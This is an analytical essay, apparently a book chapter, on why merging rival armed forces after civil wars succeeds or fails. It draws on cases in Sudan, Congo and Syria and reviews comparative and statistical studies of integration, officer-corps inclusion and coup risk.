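In Sudan, Congo and Syria, armed groups fought over whether and how to merge, unlike in Burundi, where former enemies merged their forces first and fell out later. In Sudan and Syria, major fighting began within ten days of a missed deadline.

### How a deadline can start a war

A merger deadline sets the date when the leader of a separate armed force loses control of it. This is a form of the commitment problem, because the leader can still choose war before then.

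Suppose that control of the state is worth 5 a year for twenty years, a total of 100, and that the government and a separate force split this value evenly until they merge. As in the earlier worked example, each side loses 10 if they go to war. The separate force would win a war with probability 0.5 before the merger and 0.2 after it. If later gains are worth as much as immediate ones, the separate force's leader can expect the following.

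| Merger due in | Fight just before it | Merge, then take what a weaker force could still win | Loss from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 + 35 = 40 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 27 |
| 10 years | 25 + 15 = 40 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 15 |

Fighting today is also worth 40, so the leader loses nothing by waiting until just before the deadline. The government in the earlier example could pay at most 15 in advance, which would be just enough to make up for a merger in ten years but not for one in two years.

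A slow merger can frighten the government instead. If the separate force spent the ten years recruiting and raised its chance of winning to 0.7, a government that waited and then had to fight would get 30, compared with 40 from fighting at once. So each side may prefer fighting to accepting certain timetables.

Missing a deadline doesn't have to lead to war. When Mozambique's demobilisation ran late, the United Nations postponed the election, so neither side had to choose between disarming by the original deadline and attacking.

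### Sudan: two years or ten

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed, the Arab militias that Omar al-Bashir's government armed against rebels in Darfur from 2003. Bashir gave them a formal structure in 2013, partly to protect himself against a coup by his own army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had a gold business and earned money by sending fighters to the war in Yemen, so he did not depend on the army to pay his men. By 2023, the RSF had about 100,000 fighters, according to common estimates.

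The insurance failed in April 2019, when the army and the RSF removed Bashir together. In October 2021 they also overthrew the civilian-led government that was supposed to prepare elections. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, led the ruling council, and Hemedti was his deputy. Sudan was therefore planning to merge two armies that had been allies, not enemies, and each was strong enough to threaten the other.

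In December 2022 both generals signed a framework agreement with civilian parties. It promised a return to civilian rule and a single professional army, but left the details of the merger to later talks. By March 2023 the army wanted the RSF to join within about two years, and the RSF wanted about ten. Until the merger, the army wanted its commander-in-chief to command the RSF, while the RSF wanted to answer to a civilian head of state.

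The parties postponed signing the final agreement from 1 April to 6 April, then missed that date too. Both sides were moving troops by then, and on 13 April the army publicly condemned an RSF deployment near the air base at Merowe, in the north. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April, and each side accused the other of firing first. The war has since driven more than ten million people from their homes.

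The generals could have settled on five or six years, so the gap between two years and ten can't explain this by itself. Command was much harder to compromise on, because neither man could trust a merger date while the other controlled what happened before it. If Burhan could give the RSF orders from the first day, he could post its officers elsewhere, cut off its recruiting and leave little to merge by the second year. If he could not, Hemedti could spend the whole transition building up a rival army with his own gold and foreign allies.

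Several other causes of the war would have existed without a merger plan. A civilian government might have taken away both forces' businesses, or prosecuted their commanders for killings in Darfur and for the massacre of protesters in Khartoum in June 2019. Islamists from Bashir's old party, who still had friends among the officers, opposed the framework agreement and had much to gain from wrecking it. Egypt favoured the army, and many governments and researchers accuse the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which it denies. The two generals were also competing to rule the country.

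The merger dispute explains the timing better than any of these. Burhan and Hemedti had been rivals for years, and the war began when signing the agreement would have committed one of them to losing that dispute. But dropping the merger from the agreement would probably only have delayed the war, since the RSF was growing and the army knew it. The mediators were wrong to press for a signing date before anyone had settled who would command the forces, and while there was no outside force in the country to protect whichever side gave way.

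An earlier war in Sudan had begun inside a merged army. The 1972 Addis Ababa agreement ended the first civil war between north and south, and about 6,000 southern rebels joined the national army and served in the south. The merger lasted eleven years, largely because the former rebels stayed close to home. In 1983 the government tried to move southern troops north. A battalion at Bor mutinied that May, and its soldiers helped found the Sudan People's Liberation Army, which fought the government until 2005.

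### Congo: one rule for most rebels and another for the CNDP

An order to leave home also set off a mutiny in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The 2003 peace settlement merged the government's army, the main rebel movements and various local militias into a new national army through a process called *brassage*, French for mixing or brewing. Fighters went to a camp, where they chose between the army and civilian life. Instructors broke up the old units, trained the men together for some weeks and sent them out as new brigades, often far from where they had fought.

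Brassage integrated soldiers individually, and it was a poor way to build an army. Senior officers stole the soldiers' pay, and the soldiers robbed civilians. As in South Africa, commanders had claimed far more men than they had, and in Congo they could pocket the wages of the invented soldiers. President Joseph Kabila also kept his large presidential guard out of the mixing. Still, the mixed brigades seldom split along old factional lines, unlike Zimbabwe's in 1981.

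Laurent Nkunda, a Tutsi general from one of the rebel movements, refused to take part in the merger. He argued that if his men were sent to distant provinces, nobody would protect Congolese Tutsis in the eastern province of North Kivu from the FDLR, a militia whose founders included men responsible for the Rwandan genocide. The FDLR was a real threat, but Nkunda also stood to lose land, tax revenue and Rwandan support. In 2006 he organised his followers as the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP).

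The army could not defeat Nkunda, so in early 2007 the government agreed to a special arrangement called *mixage*. Whole CNDP battalions joined government ones in brigades that stayed in North Kivu. The state paid and supplied Nkunda's men, but they still obeyed him, and he used them against the FDLR. The arrangement collapsed within the year, and by late 2008 the CNDP was at the edge of Goma, the provincial capital.

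Congo and Rwanda then made a deal that changed the CNDP's leadership but little else. Rwanda arrested Nkunda in January 2009. Bosco Ntaganda, whom the International Criminal Court wanted for war crimes, took over and brought the CNDP into the army within weeks. A peace agreement followed on 23 March. Ntaganda became a general, and his officers got important commands in the two Kivu provinces, where they kept their own chain of command and made money from minerals and smuggling.

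This bloc integration gave the rebels nearly the best terms they could have asked for, and it lasted three years. The government wanted to post the former CNDP officers to other parts of the country, and foreign governments were pressing it to arrest Ntaganda. In April 2012 he and other officers mutinied. Some of them formed M23, named after the agreement of 23 March, which they said the government had broken. M23 took Goma that November. United Nations investigators reported that Rwanda was arming and directing the group, which Rwanda denied. Congolese troops and a new UN combat brigade defeated M23 in 2013.

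Many former CNDP soldiers stayed in the army in 2012, so joining as a bloc did not make every unit revolt. But those who did revolt still had their commanders, their weapons and a friendly border, unlike soldiers who had gone through brassage and been posted a thousand kilometres away.

### Did Congo reward rebellion?

Nkunda's officers defied the Congolese army for years and ended up as colonels and generals, with better posts than men who had stayed loyal. Other commanders could hardly have missed this. Smaller militias also brought their own colonels to the talks of 2008 and 2009. An ambitious local commander could probably get promoted faster by taking some men into the bush, attacking a few villages and negotiating a return than by waiting for the ministry to promote him.

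The offers also had a benefit, since Congo could not beat the CNDP in 2009 and the alternative was more fighting around Goma. A rank is worth giving if it ends a war. The trouble came from repeating the offer, because each new round showed everyone else that the last one had not been final. South Africa's guerrillas, by contrast, could not get better ranks by going back to war.

Rewards do not explain M23 very well. Ntaganda already had a general's rank and a large income in 2012, and he rebelled when he was about to lose them. After 2013 the government refused to take M23 back into the army as a force. Many of its fighters stayed in camps in Uganda and Rwanda, and the movement took up arms again in late 2021 and captured Goma a second time in January 2025. Refusing to reintegrate M23 did not prevent another rebellion, because the group still had shelter and a neighbour willing to help it.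 Rewarding rebels with ranks probably did more to multiply small armed groups than to create M23, the most dangerous one.

### Syria's deadline passes

Syria's government also had to choose between taking in a powerful force whole and breaking it up. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led coalition formed in 2015, had been the main US partner against Islamic State and ran much of the north-east. Estimates from early and mid-2025 gave them around 100,000 fighters, according to *Syrian Democratic Forces*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had led the Islamist rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

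On 10 March 2025 al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to bring the north-east's military and civilian institutions into the state. Damascus would take over the border crossings, the airport and the oil and gas fields, and the agreement guaranteed Kurdish rights. The two sides were to carry all this out by the end of 2025, according to *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a timeline for the Syrian state news agency.

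The SDF and Damascus had not agreed on how the fighters would join. The SDF wanted to enter the army as organised formations with defined roles. Turkey, which sees the SDF's Kurdish core as an arm of the Kurdish militants it has fought for decades, insisted that fighters join one by one, according to Syria in Transition's *SDF integration is turning into a regional headache*. Damascus said the March agreement did not allow an independent military body to survive inside the state. It had been less strict with allied rebel factions, many of which had joined the new army more or less intact.

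Committees met, and some SDF fighters left Aleppo in April. But clashes broke out in the city's Kurdish districts in October, and the defence minister and Abdi had to agree a new ceasefire. In mid-January 2026, van Wilgenburg wrote in *The SDF’s Approach to Integration Talks in Syria* that there had been no tangible progress on the agreement's eight points.

By then the war had started. Lister's *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria?* (2026) dates the fighting in Aleppo's Kurdish districts to 6–10 January and its spread across the Euphrates to 17 January. Within about a day the SDF lost roughly 80 percent of its territory. Syria in Transition's *Wise after the fact* gives the two competing accounts of who began the war, one that government forces attacked Kurdish neighbourhoods in late December and the other that the SDF escalated first with snipers and drones.

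The SDF let the end-of-2025 deadline pass, and Damascus, the stronger side, launched the main offensive soon afterwards. This does not quite fit the deadline argument, under which the SDF should have fought before the deadline because it was about to lose its separate force. The deadline seems to have mattered mostly because Damascus no longer felt bound to wait once it had passed.

The SDF also seems to have badly overestimated its own strength. Lister estimates that Arabs made up 65 to 70 percent of its fighters, and its rule over Arab areas had long caused resentment. When the government advanced, Arab tribal fighters turned on the SDF, and some of its own Arab units defected, including the Sanadid militia of the Shammar tribe. The United States did not intervene. The SDF had 100,000 fighters on paper but turned out to be a much smaller Kurdish army, and nobody could be sure of that until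 the fighting started. This misjudgement may therefore have contributed as much to the war as the commitment problem did. The two sides had failed to reach a deal for ten months, but they reached one in less than a fortnight once both could see the result.

### From whole divisions to four brigades

The terms on offer moved as fast as the front line.

| Date | How SDF fighters would enter the army |
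|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | Three divisions and three brigades |
| 18 January | As individuals |
| 29–30 January | Four brigades |

Damascus seemed ready to accept the early January version, according to *Preventing Further Escalation in Syria’s North East*, but the SDF refused the attached condition. Two weeks later Abdi had to sign a ceasefire that gave up Raqqa and Deir al-Zour provinces and dropped the demand to join as a bloc. The agreement at the end of the month restored some of what he had conceded. Three brigades, named after Hasakah, Qamishli and Malikiya, would form a new division in the north-east, and a fourth, for the town of Kobani, would join a division based in Aleppo.

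Damascus made concessions even though it had won easily. It may have wanted to avoid fighting through Kurdish cities, where the SDF's remaining men would have been defending their own homes. The EUAA profile cites estimates of 50,000 to 80,000 SDF fighters in late January, a large force even if those figures are too high. Four Kurdish brigades in the far north-east were also much less of a threat than an SDF that held the oil fields and half of Raqqa province.

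The United States was one of the agreement's main guarantors, according to Rudaw's *SDF chief Mazloum Abdi announces dissolution of Kurdish-led force*, but it is a doubtful one for the Kurds. It had just watched the SDF, its old partner, lose most of its land, and by 2026 its main interest was a stable government in Damascus. The Kurdish brigades are therefore relying mostly on al-Sharaa's reluctance to start another fight.

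The Jerusalem Post's *Kurdish-led SDF dissolves to integrate with Syrian army* reports that in March Damascus made Sipan Hamo, the commander of the SDF's Kurdish core, deputy defence minister for the east. In April the two sides were still arguing over issues that would determine how much influence the SDF kept as a bloc: the chain of command, the ranks of SDF officers and the future of the Kurdish police, the Asayish. In early May the authorities announced that all four brigades had joined the army.

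Abdi held out longest for a separate command. Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026) reports that the SDF's dissolution was still under negotiation in early August. On 25 August, at the presidential palace in Damascus, Abdi declared the SDF and the Kurdish-led administration dissolved. He became an adviser to al-Sharaa.

### What the Kurds kept

The brigades count as bloc integration, though they lack a headquarters of their own. Rudaw reported at the time of the dissolution that former SDF fighters were serving together and had stayed in the Kurdish region. In October, *Hasakah Brigade* (2026), a report by the Kurdish news agency ANHA, found that brigade at three bases around Hasakah, as part of the army's Second Corps. The Kurdish brigades are larger than Bosnia's separate battalions, but Syria's Kurds have no veto over how the army is used.

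The blocs may also be fairly small. The New Arab reports that around 5,000 people have moved to the defence ministry, with another 4,000 from the SDF's internal security going to the interior ministry. That is less than a fifth of even the lower estimate of the SDF's strength in January. Most of the 5,000 have been going through retraining centres near Damascus, and senior SDF commanders must also retrain before they can hold formal ranks. In South Africa, similar courses gave the old army a good deal of control over who was promoted.

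The all-female Women's Protection Units (YPJ) have still not been merged into Syria's government forces. They have about 1,500 members, down from 5,000 at their peak, according to AP's *Tensions flare in Syria’s Kurdish northeast as government integration deal moves forward* (2026). The army has no women, so the YPJ asked to join the interior ministry as a regiment in its special missions department. The ministry offered to take more women, but not in that department. In late October the YPJ's spokesperson was still demanding that it keep its command structure and autonomy, according to The New Region's *YPJ says must maintain ‘autonomy’ as Syria integration talks continue*. Some of the women later attended the ministry's academy and had returned by 15 November, but the ministry had neither completed the merger nor paid them, according to ANHA's *Technical arrangements delay completion of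 integration process for YPJ* (2026).

Noah Bonsey of the International Crisis Group told AP in September that the compromises favoured Damascus, but that stepping back from a wider war and then carrying out a deal was "quite an accomplishment". That seems fair. Chatham House's *Syria on moving sands* argues that the settlement has only postponed the conflict. It points out that the dispute over whether to integrate people as blocs or as individuals has moved into civilian government, where the main Kurdish party wants to fill official posts in groups and Damascus wants to appoint people one at a time. Both views can be right, since a long enough delay may give people reasons not to fight.

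The four brigades resemble the CNDP in 2009. They serve among their own people in their home areas, under a government that would probably like to disperse them one day. The main difference is that the CNDP had support from Rwanda across the border, while the Kurdish brigades face a hostile Turkey. They would find it much harder to survive outside the army, which makes a mutiny less likely but also gives Damascus less reason to keep its promises. If the government orders the Hasakah Brigade to another part of Syria, as Sudan did with its southern troops and Congo tried to do with the CNDP's officers, the brigade's response will show how far the merger has gone.

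For now, most of the trouble is outside the barracks. In September a group of Arab men abducted and killed a Kurdish soldier who had moved from the SDF to the army. Kurdish students have protested because a decree that recognises their language in schools allows it only three classes a week. On 13 November pro-government demonstrators set out for Qamishli to demand that the state take full control of the province. McKeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [44.2026]* reports that state security forces stopped them at a checkpoint about 20 kilometres from the city. Channels sympathetic to the SDF then shared video of masked, armed Kurdish men driving through Qamishli's Arab neighbourhoods. The men wore no unit badges, so it is unclear whether they belonged to the merged forces or to a group that never joined.

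## What comparison across civil wars shows

The mergers from Zimbabwe to Syria differed in almost every respect, so comparing them provides a rough check on explanations of why some held and others did not. Sudan and Congo have two rows each in the table because each tried two very different mergers.

| Merger | Relative strength | Control of ranks and command | Forces left outside | Outside guarantor | Extent of the merger | Later violence |
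|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 1980 | ZANLA larger than ZIPRA; Rhodesian army undefeated | Shared, then ZANU-PF's | Presidential Guard, 5 Brigade | None after the election | Broad, in mixed battalions | Factional fighting 1980–81; some 20,000 killed 1983–87 |
| South Africa, 1994 | Old army far stronger, but the ANC won the election | Old army's standards, under ANC ministers | No large force | None | Broad, by absorption | No new war |
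| Mozambique, 1992 | Stalemate | Equal until 1995 | Dhlakama's guards | UN troops until after the 1994 election | 13 percent of registered fighters | Fighting from 2013 |
| Lebanon, 1991 | Syria stronger than any militia | Old army's | Hezbollah | Syria, until 2005 | About 3,075 militiamen; old brigades mixed | Street fighting in 2008; no new civil war |
| Bosnia, 2006 | Federation army larger than the Serb one | Shared among three peoples, each with a veto | No large force | NATO, then EU troops | Complete but small, in separate battalions | No new war |
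| Burundi, 2004 | Stalemate | At most half for any ethnic group | Ruling party's youth militia | UN troops, 2004–06 | Broad, in mixed units | Coup attempt and killings in 2015 |
| Sudan, 1972 | Government stronger | Government's | No large force | None | About 6,000 rebels, serving near home | War from 1983 to 2005 |
| Sudan, 2023 | Two strong forces | In dispute | The whole RSF | None | Never began | War since April 2023 |
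| Congo, 2003 | No side able to win | Shared among the factions | Presidential guard, Nkunda's men | UN troops | Broad, in mixed brigades | Repeated fighting in the east |
| Congo, 2009 | Army unable to defeat the CNDP | CNDP kept its own chain of command | Other militias | UN troops | Whole force, under its own officers | Mutiny and war in 2012–13, and again from 2021 |
| Syria, 2026 | Government far stronger | Mostly the government's | Women's Protection Units | United States, a doubtful one | About 5,000 people, in four brigades | Scattered killings so far |

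### Patterns, and the cases that break them

Taking more former rebels into the army did not bring more peace. Zimbabwe in 1980 and Congo in 2003 integrated far more of them than Mozambique or Lebanon did, and both had worse internal violence afterwards.

Whether anyone kept a separate force mattered more. In Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Congo and, in 2023, Sudan, much of the later violence involved a force that had stayed outside the merged army or had joined it with its own commanders still in charge. South Africa and Bosnia left no large force outside, and neither has gone back to war. But senior officers attempted a coup in Burundi in 2015, and Sudan's southern rebels mutinied after eleven years in the army. The pattern is also partly circular, since a commander who expects to fight again has a strong reason to stay out.

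Foreign troops were in Mozambique, Lebanon, Bosnia and Burundi while the armies merged, and none of those countries returned to full-scale civil war in the next ten years. Zimbabwe and Sudan had no such protection. But South Africa's merger succeeded without it, and fighting continued in Congo even though thousands of UN troops were there during both of its mergers.

Settlements also tended to hold where the side that lost political power kept some military power. South Africa's old army and Burundi's Tutsis both kept some, while Zimbabwe's ZAPU lost the election and then its military power. Mozambique fits this pattern less well, because Renamo soon lost both the election and its equal share of the command, yet large-scale fighting did not return until 2013.

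Orders that moved former rebels away from home set off mutinies in Sudan in 1983 and in Congo in 2012. Lebanon sent the mainly Shia Sixth Brigade to the Christian side of Beirut without a mutiny, but more than 30,000 Syrian troops were in the country at the time.

Eleven mergers are too few to separate the effects of five possible causes, particularly when the causes tend to occur together. For example, a side that is clearly stronger usually controls the ranks, decides who stays outside the merged army and can refuse a guarantor.

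### Krebs and Licklider's eleven cases

The best-known comparison of cases is Licklider's *New Armies from Old* (2014), a collection of studies of mergers by specialists on each country. The larger project covered Bosnia, Burundi, Congo, Lebanon, Mozambique, the Philippines, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Sudan's first merger. Licklider had expected mergers to be difficult but to make new wars less likely. He came to believe that they were not difficult and did not make new wars less likely.

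Krebs and Licklider then studied the same eleven countries in *United They Fall*. They used process tracing, following events in each country to see whether the merger had caused the peace or the return to war. They sorted the countries by the depth of their mergers as follows.

| Depth of the merger | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Substantial new violence |
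| Mixed | Bosnia, Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa | Something close to durable peace |
| Substantial | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique | Fairly durable peace |

Of the eleven countries, the four with new violence are the same four that had shallow mergers. If depth and violence were unrelated, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 330. Krebs and Licklider accept the correlation, but they argue that the politics that shaped each merger also shaped the peace, so the merger did not decide the outcome in any of the countries.

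The Philippines is their clearest example. The Moro National Liberation Front made peace with the government because it was losing the war. Because it was weak, it got only a shallow merger, and a rival, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, replaced it as the main rebel force and kept fighting. A more generous merger would have given posts to a movement that could no longer end the fighting. In Sudan, by their account, the push for a deeper merger did harm, because the war returned when President Gaafar Nimeiri tried to deepen the merger and strengthen the central state.

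The grades for these mergers are debatable. Mozambique counts as a substantial merger although only 13 percent of its registered fighters joined, while Zimbabwe counts as shallow although its new battalions were half ZANLA and half ZIPRA. Both grades have some basis, such as the equal high command in Mozambique and the later dominance of one party in Zimbabwe. But anyone who grades a merger years later knows whether violence followed, which can make it easy to judge a failed merger as shallow.

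Congo's outcome has also changed since Krebs and Licklider finished their research in early 2015. The country seemed reasonably stable then, but M23 has since captured Goma again. If Congo is counted among the violent cases, the probability of such a match arising by chance is about 1 in 66. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, so the argument is about what caused the match.

All eleven countries merged their armies to some extent, so we can compare deep mergers with shallow ones but cannot see what happens without a merger. Some effects would also be hard to detect through process tracing because they leave little evidence. For example, a former rebel general who stays loyal to keep his salary is unlikely to say so.

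### Promised mergers and completed ones

Statistical studies can include countries that did not merge rival armies. Licklider notes that most of these studies, including Walter (2002), DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009) and Toft (2010), find that mergers are associated with lasting peace. He objects that nearly all of them treat every merger as equivalent and count one as soon as the parties promise it. That standard would credit Mozambique with the army it was promised, 30,000 soldiers with half from Renamo, rather than the army it actually formed.

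Hoddie and Hartzell avoid part of this problem because they checked whether the parties to their 16 agreements had carried out the military terms. They found that complete implementation favours peace, but this link is partly automatic. Carrying out military terms can take years and a return to war stops the process, so only countries that stayed at peace had time to finish. A fairer test would start with countries still at peace after, say, two years, and compare those that had kept to the schedule with those that had not. With 16 agreements, each group would be small.

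In the first systematic study of agreements to merge rebels into the army, Glassmyer and Sambanis found no significant effect on peacebuilding in either the short or the long term. They attribute this partly to agreements being badly designed and not fully carried out, which left nobody with a believable guarantee of security. They also point out that "military integration" covers many different policies, which are likely to have different effects.

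Such a result does not show that mergers do nothing. Hartzell counts roughly 50 civil wars from 1945 to 2006 with a promised merger and 78 without one. If a completed merger halved the chance of a new war from 40 percent to 20 percent, an unfinished merger had no effect, and the parties completed two in five promised mergers, the hypothetical results would be as follows.

| Settlement | Wars | New wars | Share |
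|---|---|---|---|
| Merger promised and completed | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Merger promised but not completed | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| No merger promised | 78 | 31 | 40% |

A study that counted promises to merge armies would compare 16 new wars in 50 cases with a promise (32 percent) to 31 in 78 cases without one (40 percent). That gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so it would very probably not be statistically significant. Counting only completed mergers would raise the gap to 20 points, but the margin of error would also be about 20 points. Even with perfect records of every war since 1945, researchers could easily fail to detect the effect of a policy that cut the risk in half.

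### Do mergers happen in easy cases or hard ones?

The other main difficulty, which a larger sample would not solve, is that nobody assigns mergers to countries at random. Enemies who already trust each other may find it easy to merge their armies, so the merger appears to produce a peace that would have come anyway. Mediators may also insist on a merger where the two sides trust each other least, which makes merging look like the cause of a war that was always likely.

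The bias can be large in either direction. In a hypothetical set of 100 settlements, half are easy cases, each with a 20 percent chance of a new war, and half are hard cases, each with a 60 percent chance. In the first row of the table, 35 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones merge their armies. In the second row, 10 of the easy cases and 35 of the hard ones do.

| Assumption | New wars after a merger | New wars without one |
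|---|---|---|
| Mergers have no effect and happen mostly in easy cases | 29% | 49% |
| Mergers halve the risk and happen mostly in hard cases | 26% | 31% |

A researcher who saw only the percentages would wrongly conclude both that mergers work well in the first world and that they hardly matter in the second.

There is evidence of selection toward both easy and hard cases. Bosnia, a very easy case, merged its armies after ten years of enforced peace. Congo took in the CNDP because it could not defeat the group. Foreign involvement probably leads to more mergers in hard cases. Krebs and Licklider judge that foreigners played a decisive role in five of their eleven mergers and a major role in three more. They also report that local parties often commit to a merger and then fail to carry it out.

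In the published studies, roughly speaking, promised mergers seem useless and completed ones seem to work. The studies would show this pattern if completed mergers kept the peace. They would also show it if no merger had any effect, but foreigners obtained promises in hard cases and the parties completed mergers mainly in easy ones. The contrast between promised and completed mergers therefore cannot settle whether completing a merger keeps the peace.

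### Who gets the senior posts

The more recent *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence* (Berg 2020) examines who commands the army after the war, and finds larger effects. It covers 44 countries over a combined 855 years of peace between 1960 and 2012. Of the just over 60 periods of peace in the data, 48 percent ended in another major civil war, defined as one with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

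Berg uses a Cox model, which estimates the risk of war in each year for countries that are still at peace:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the basic risk after t years of peace, each x is a feature of the country, such as its income or the way its last war ended, and each b measures how much that feature affects the risk. If exp(b) is 0.5, for example, the feature halves the risk in every year. The model allows the basic risk to rise or fall over time.

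Countries that do not exclude people from senior military posts because of their ethnicity, religion or party have a risk of new war up to 79 percent lower than countries that do (exp(b) as low as 0.21). If a country with such exclusion had a 6 percent risk of war each year, the largest reduction would give a similar country without it a risk of about 1.3 percent. Over five years, the chance of a new war would be 27 percent in the first country and 6 percent in the second.

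Publishing enough of the military budget for civilians to check it was associated with a 74 percent lower risk. Keeping serving officers out of the presidency and the defence ministry also seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Berg controlled for other differences between countries.

Berg also tested mergers directly and found that agreements to merge had no detectable effect. Completed mergers seemed to reduce the risk, but this result depended on how Berg set up the model and was weaker than the one for senior posts. The risk fell markedly where countries both merged the ordinary soldiers and opened the officer corps. This agrees with Johnson's results, although Johnson measured the terms of settlements and Berg measured what armies did.

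There is some reason to doubt the size of the effect. The estimates rest on only about 30 new wars, and the full models include about a dozen features, so a few countries could change the figures a lot. Researchers also had to use laws, reports and academic studies to judge how open each officer corps was, and some of these sources were presumably published after the peace had failed.

Berg thinks the effect involves more than the commitment problem because it grows over time. Countries with open officer corps or public military budgets did about as well as others in the first two years, but were roughly 15 percent less likely to be back at war in the third and roughly 20 percent less likely in the fifth. However, the sample leaves out any peace that lasted less than two years, so it could hardly have shown an early difference. This also excludes the quick collapses that commitment theory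 is mostly about.

The 1,000-death threshold would probably miss the killings in Matabeleland, where most of the dead were civilians, and the fighting in Mozambique after 2013. Berg got broadly similar results with a threshold of 25 battle deaths, but that would still miss massacres of people who were not fighting.

Berg finds that about two-thirds of the civil wars that restarted in these years had been over for at least three years, and the average gap was four and a half years. By then the arguments are often about budgets, promotions and appointments. A merger that looks finished after two years has not yet been through the period when many settlements fail.

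### Separate units and friendly militias

Bloc integration should make rebels feel safer, but it may not reduce the risk of another war. Bussmann, a political scientist, studied 77 societies after internal conflicts and found that war was more likely to return where rebel forces stayed separate during the merger. It was also more likely to return where the military played an important part in the economy. Both findings fit Sudan's RSF and Congo's CNDP.

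Bussmann's result is a reason for caution about bloc integration, but it does not prove that the practice causes wars. Rebels insist on staying together when they expect trouble, as Nkunda did, and a government agrees when it is too weak to refuse. Forcing such a group to disperse might start the war sooner. The sample also puts conflicts in Spain, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Kingdom alongside very different ones in Bosnia and Burundi.

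Bussmann also cites Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), who found that peacekeeping troops are associated with a lower risk of new war but observer missions are not. That may help explain why the Commonwealth's monitors did so little for ZIPRA, though they also left too early to be a good test of the finding.

Governments take pro-government militias into their armies as well as rebels. *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal* covers 160 of these militias in 144 postwar settings. By the twelfth year, countries that had taken them into the security forces had a 45 percent higher risk of renewed conflict than those that had not. Bringing them into the government was associated with a 21 percent lower risk. The increase in risk was greatest after government victories and negotiated endings, and it did not appear after rebel victories.

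These figures are relative. If the risk without a merger were 20 percent, a 45 percent increase would raise it to 29 percent. Selection could explain some of the difference, because a government is most likely to bring a militia into the army when the militia is too dangerous to disband. Still, Sudan's RSF began as a militia of this kind.

A merger can also encourage violence by armed groups that were left out of it. According to *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018), Sudan's 2005 peace agreement dealt with two armed groups when more than 24 existed, and the others then stepped up their attacks to win places in the national army. Most statistical studies measure only whether the country as a whole went back to war, so they can miss this violence unless it grows large enough to count as a war.

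### Trading a war for a coup

Studies of civil war can also miss coups, which may be over in a day and kill few people. White (2020), in *The Perils of Peace*, compared peace agreements with coup attempts around the world. Countries that had recently signed an agreement were much more likely to see a coup, especially if the agreement provided for a merger. White argues that officers see a merger as a threat to their interests because it may dissolve and rebuild their army and make them work with people they were recently fighting.

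De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* reports White's finding that the risk of a coup doubles in the year after an agreement, and describes two kinds of coup. In the first, the old army tries to stop the reform. Burundi had two coup attempts in 2001, after the Arusha agreement promised Hutus a large share of the army but three years before the merger. One officer complained that Tutsi soldiers would lose their places and be put "out into the street". In Nepal, the army chief publicly refused to take in the Maoist rebels after the 2006 agreement. When that failed, the army recruited more non-Maoists to outnumber the rebels.

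In the other kind of coup, former rebels use their new access to power. Guinea-Bissau's 1998 peace agreement gave rebels under Ansumane Mané half the ministries. President João Bernardo Vieira stalled on other terms, including disarming his own presidential guard. The former rebels had kept enough strength to punish a broken promise, as they should under the theory, but they used it to overthrow his government.

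An unfulfilled promise to merge the armies can be worse than no promise, because it alarms the old army immediately but doesn't protect the rebels until the merger happens. In Burundi in 2001, the promise alone was enough to cause trouble. South Africa lowered this risk by guaranteeing the old army's jobs before the election. De Bruin suggests keeping the army larger than it needs to be while the rebels join, so that fewer officers have a reason to revolt, though this is expensive, as South Africa also found.

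Former rebel commanders may be more obedient after victory if their movement faced severe threats during the war. Martin (2022) found this pattern in *Insurgent Armies*, a study of rebel movements that won, using a global dataset and the cases of Zimbabwe and Côte d'Ivoire. Commanders from threatened movements had less reason to challenge their leaders and less ability to raise supporters outside the army.

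In a later book, *Strong Commanders, Weak States*, Martin (2025) argues that commanders who governed territory well are harder to control afterwards. The local people still support them, so they can demand concessions, refuse to disarm their men or even attempt a coup. Commanders who ruled by force lack that support and have more reason to cooperate. If Martin is right, the rebels who treated civilians best may be the hardest to merge into an army. This also gives the sceptics some support, because much of what makes a merger work is settled before anyone designs it.

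### How defenders of mergers reply

Even if good political conditions lead to both a merger and peace, the merger may still help produce the peace, just as a careful driver is safer partly because of wearing a seat belt. In Bosnia, foreign pressure and the offer of NATO membership explain why the armies merged, but Dodik still has no army of his own because they did. Krebs and Licklider would need to show that the same conditions keep the peace equally well without a merger, which they cannot do using eleven countries that all had one.

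Berg tested whether peace produces open officer corps instead of the other way round. If it did, the link between the two should be strongest in long periods of peace. Berg found that the link weakened as the years passed, and that it was already significant in periods shorter than five years. The results also held after Berg allowed for military victory, oil income and the dominance of one ethnic group. Berg accepts that these tests cannot rule out reverse causation. They also can't detect goodwill between the parties, which Krebs and Licklider think matters most and no dataset measures well.

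Berg's examples may be more persuasive than the tests. Narrow groups dominated politics in Angola and Rwanda after their wars, so general political conditions were poor. But both governments appointed officers from other parties and ethnic groups, which Berg argues deprived would-be rebels of experienced leaders. In Iraq after 2003, exclusion from the rebuilt security forces fed the insurgency.

However, Berg's strongest result supports sharing senior posts with former enemies more than it supports merging armies, and a government can do either without the other. Libya and South Sudan show how little a merger can achieve by itself. Libya brought rebel militias under new command structures, and a faction then left the army and restarted the war in 2014. South Sudan's army took in a rival force under a 2006 agreement, and later split into factions that fought a civil war.

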